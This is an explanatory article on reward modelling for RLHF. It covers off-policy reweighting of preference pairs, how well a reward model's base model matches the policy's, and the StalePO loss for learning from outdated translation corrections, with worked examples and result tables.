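The same problem can develop during reinforcement learning even if the reward model starts out well matched to the policy. For example, a reward model for summaries might be able to learn only one of two rules, "longer is better" or "shorter is better". When two summaries are both under 100 words, the longer one is better because it leaves out less, but when both are over 100 words, the shorter one is better because it rambles less. When one is under 100 words and the other is over, each is equally likely to be better.

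The starting policy writes short summaries, of 100 words or fewer, 90% of the time. In 1,000 pairs, about 810 have two short summaries, 10 have two long ones and 180 have one of each. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is right for the 810 short pairs and wrong for the 10 long ones. Reinforcement learning then makes the summaries longer, until 70% of them are long. The rule is now wrong for the 49% of pairs with two long summaries and right for the 9% with two short ones, but the reward model's scores keep rising.

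Collecting a million more pairs from the starting policy would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. A more flexible reward model could learn both rules, but real reward models are also too simple to capture human preferences everywhere, so they fit best where they have the most training data.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* corrects for this by multiplying each old pair's loss by a weight:

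$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r)}$$

π_now and π_start are the probabilities that the current and starting policies give to the chosen answer *y_c* and the rejected answer *y_r*. In the example, short summaries have become a third as likely and long ones seven times as likely, so a pair of short summaries gets a weight of 1/9 and a pair of long ones gets 49. The 810 short pairs then count as 90 and the 10 long pairs as 490, so the retrained reward model learns that shorter is better without any new labels.

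The weighting in this example is risky because almost half of the total weight rests on ten pairs, and one wrong label among them counts 49 times. The researchers therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in their language-model experiments. Real answers are hundreds of tokens long, so the ratios can be enormous, but even a ratio of e²⁰⁰ shrinks to about 1.22, so most pairs probably still counted almost equally.

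### Where the gain came from

The researchers trained policies in three stages and retrained the reward model with new weights before the second and third. One of Skywork's 2024 reward models stood in for people, both to label the pairs and to judge the results. The table shows how often the policies beat reference answers:

| Task and policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With two corrections |
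|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

With GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

However, the method also changes the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point. After each correction, it measures drift from the current policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, changing the penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. Adding one correction brought it to 68.6%, and a second brought it to 71.7%, so the reweighting added between one and four points. That part of the gain is uncertain, because results in the main experiment varied by about two or three points between random seeds.

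### Does the reward model need the policy's base model?

A reward model can also be a poor match for a policy from the start. Malik and colleagues built some reward models on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and others on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then used both kinds to train the same Tülu 3 policy. The two base models both started as Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training.

They tried each reward model both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-16 selection, where it picked one of sixteen answers from the policy. The table shows the reward models trained with the same settings:

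| Reward model built on | Trained on pairs from | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Skywork and Tülu 3 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tülu 3 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tülu 3 | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu 3 | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu 3 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

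The Llama-based reward models did better on the benchmark and at choosing among answers, but much worse in reinforcement learning. The one with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points from its starting value of 54.1, while the Tülu-based ones raised it by between five and six points. A weaker penalty for drift didn't close the gap.

The two uses may give different results because errors build up differently. Picking one of sixteen answers leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning moves it towards whatever the reward model overrates. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tülu policy towards answers like Llama's, though they didn't test whether this caused the poor results.

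They also didn't try a Llama policy with a Tülu-based reward model, so they can't rule out that Llama Instruct is simply a bad starting point for a reward model in this kind of training. Liu and colleagues' results suggest there is no general rule. Their 8B reward model from 2024, built on Llama 3.1, improved a Qwen policy by about six points but made a Llama 3.1 policy slightly worse.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe, including its data, instead of downloading the model. A preference dataset can then stay useful longer than the reward models trained on it, because developers can train a new reward model on the same pairs for each new policy.

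### Old answers that are still better at something

A win rate like the one in Sun and colleagues' test may not show that an old dataset is still better in some respects. *StalePO* addresses such a case in translation at Amazon, where old human corrections are worse overall than the new model's translations but better on a few qualities, such as following the company's style guide.

The researchers confirmed that old corrections stay close to the old system's output. Of 24,220 Hindi corrections, 55% were fewer edits away from the old system's output than from the new model's, and 24% were more edits away.

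In each training pair, the correction is the chosen translation and the old system's raw output is the rejected one. DPO would be free to make the correction more likely, including everything in it that is worse than the new model's own work. *StalePO* instead uses a loss that favours making both translations less likely, and the rejected one most of all:

$$L = \sigma(r_c) - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

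Here *r* is the quantity DPO uses, a constant times the logarithm of how much more likely a translation has become since training began. Both start at zero. The table compares two ways of reaching the same difference between them:

| Change during training | *r_c* | *r_r* | DPO loss | *StalePO*'s loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction more likely, old output less likely | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.15 |
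| Both less likely | −1 | −3 | 0.13 | −0.61 |

DPO treats the two outcomes as equally good, while the new loss clearly favours the second. The policy can then move away from the old output's faults without moving towards the correction.

Lowering the probability of two translations could damage the policy's other abilities, so the method adds a term to the loss to protect them. Before training, the policy translates each text. If training makes that translation less likely, the loss rises by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its starting probability to its current one, which is 0.69 if the probability halves. If training makes it more likely, the term is zero. A third component takes into account how much the policy's next-token probabilities have shifted at each position, to keep the policy from concentrating on a few words.

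### What the corrections were still worth

The researchers trained GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on about 24,000 Hindi pairs that they had selected for improvements in style and punctuation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked new translations for seven qualities. The table shows the change in the share that passed all seven, in percentage points:

| Training method | Change |
|---|---|
| SFT on the corrections | +1.8 |
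| DPO | −0.4 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 |
| DPO with the token-level component | +0.5 |
| Downward loss alone | +0.6 |
| Downward loss with the anchor | +7.4 |
| All three components | +14.9 |

Professional translators checked a sample of 2,000 segments and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. Most of the gain came from style and fluency, the qualities the researchers had selected the pairs for. Accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to Claude and 3.5 according to the translators, partly because the policy left more short passages untranslated.

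The policy did more than copy the editors' style. In one example, the corrections use a formal Hindi word for "enter", while the trained policy writes the English word in Hindi script, as the style guide requires. Geng and colleagues saw a much cruder case of a policy going beyond its training examples when DPO led it to write far more headings than either answer had.

Old corrections can also mislead developers who use them as reference translations. SFT looked best by BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference, with a gain of 8.4 points, and *StalePO* looked worst. SFT had trained the new model to reproduce references that it could already surpass.

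On 10,000 unselected Turkish pairs, the gain was only 4.6 points, and no translators checked it. The new model was already better at Turkish, so the corrections helped less. Once a new model beats the corrections on every quality, they give the method no useful training signal. The method is also the wrong choice when the corrections are better throughout, because it would push the policy away from good translations.
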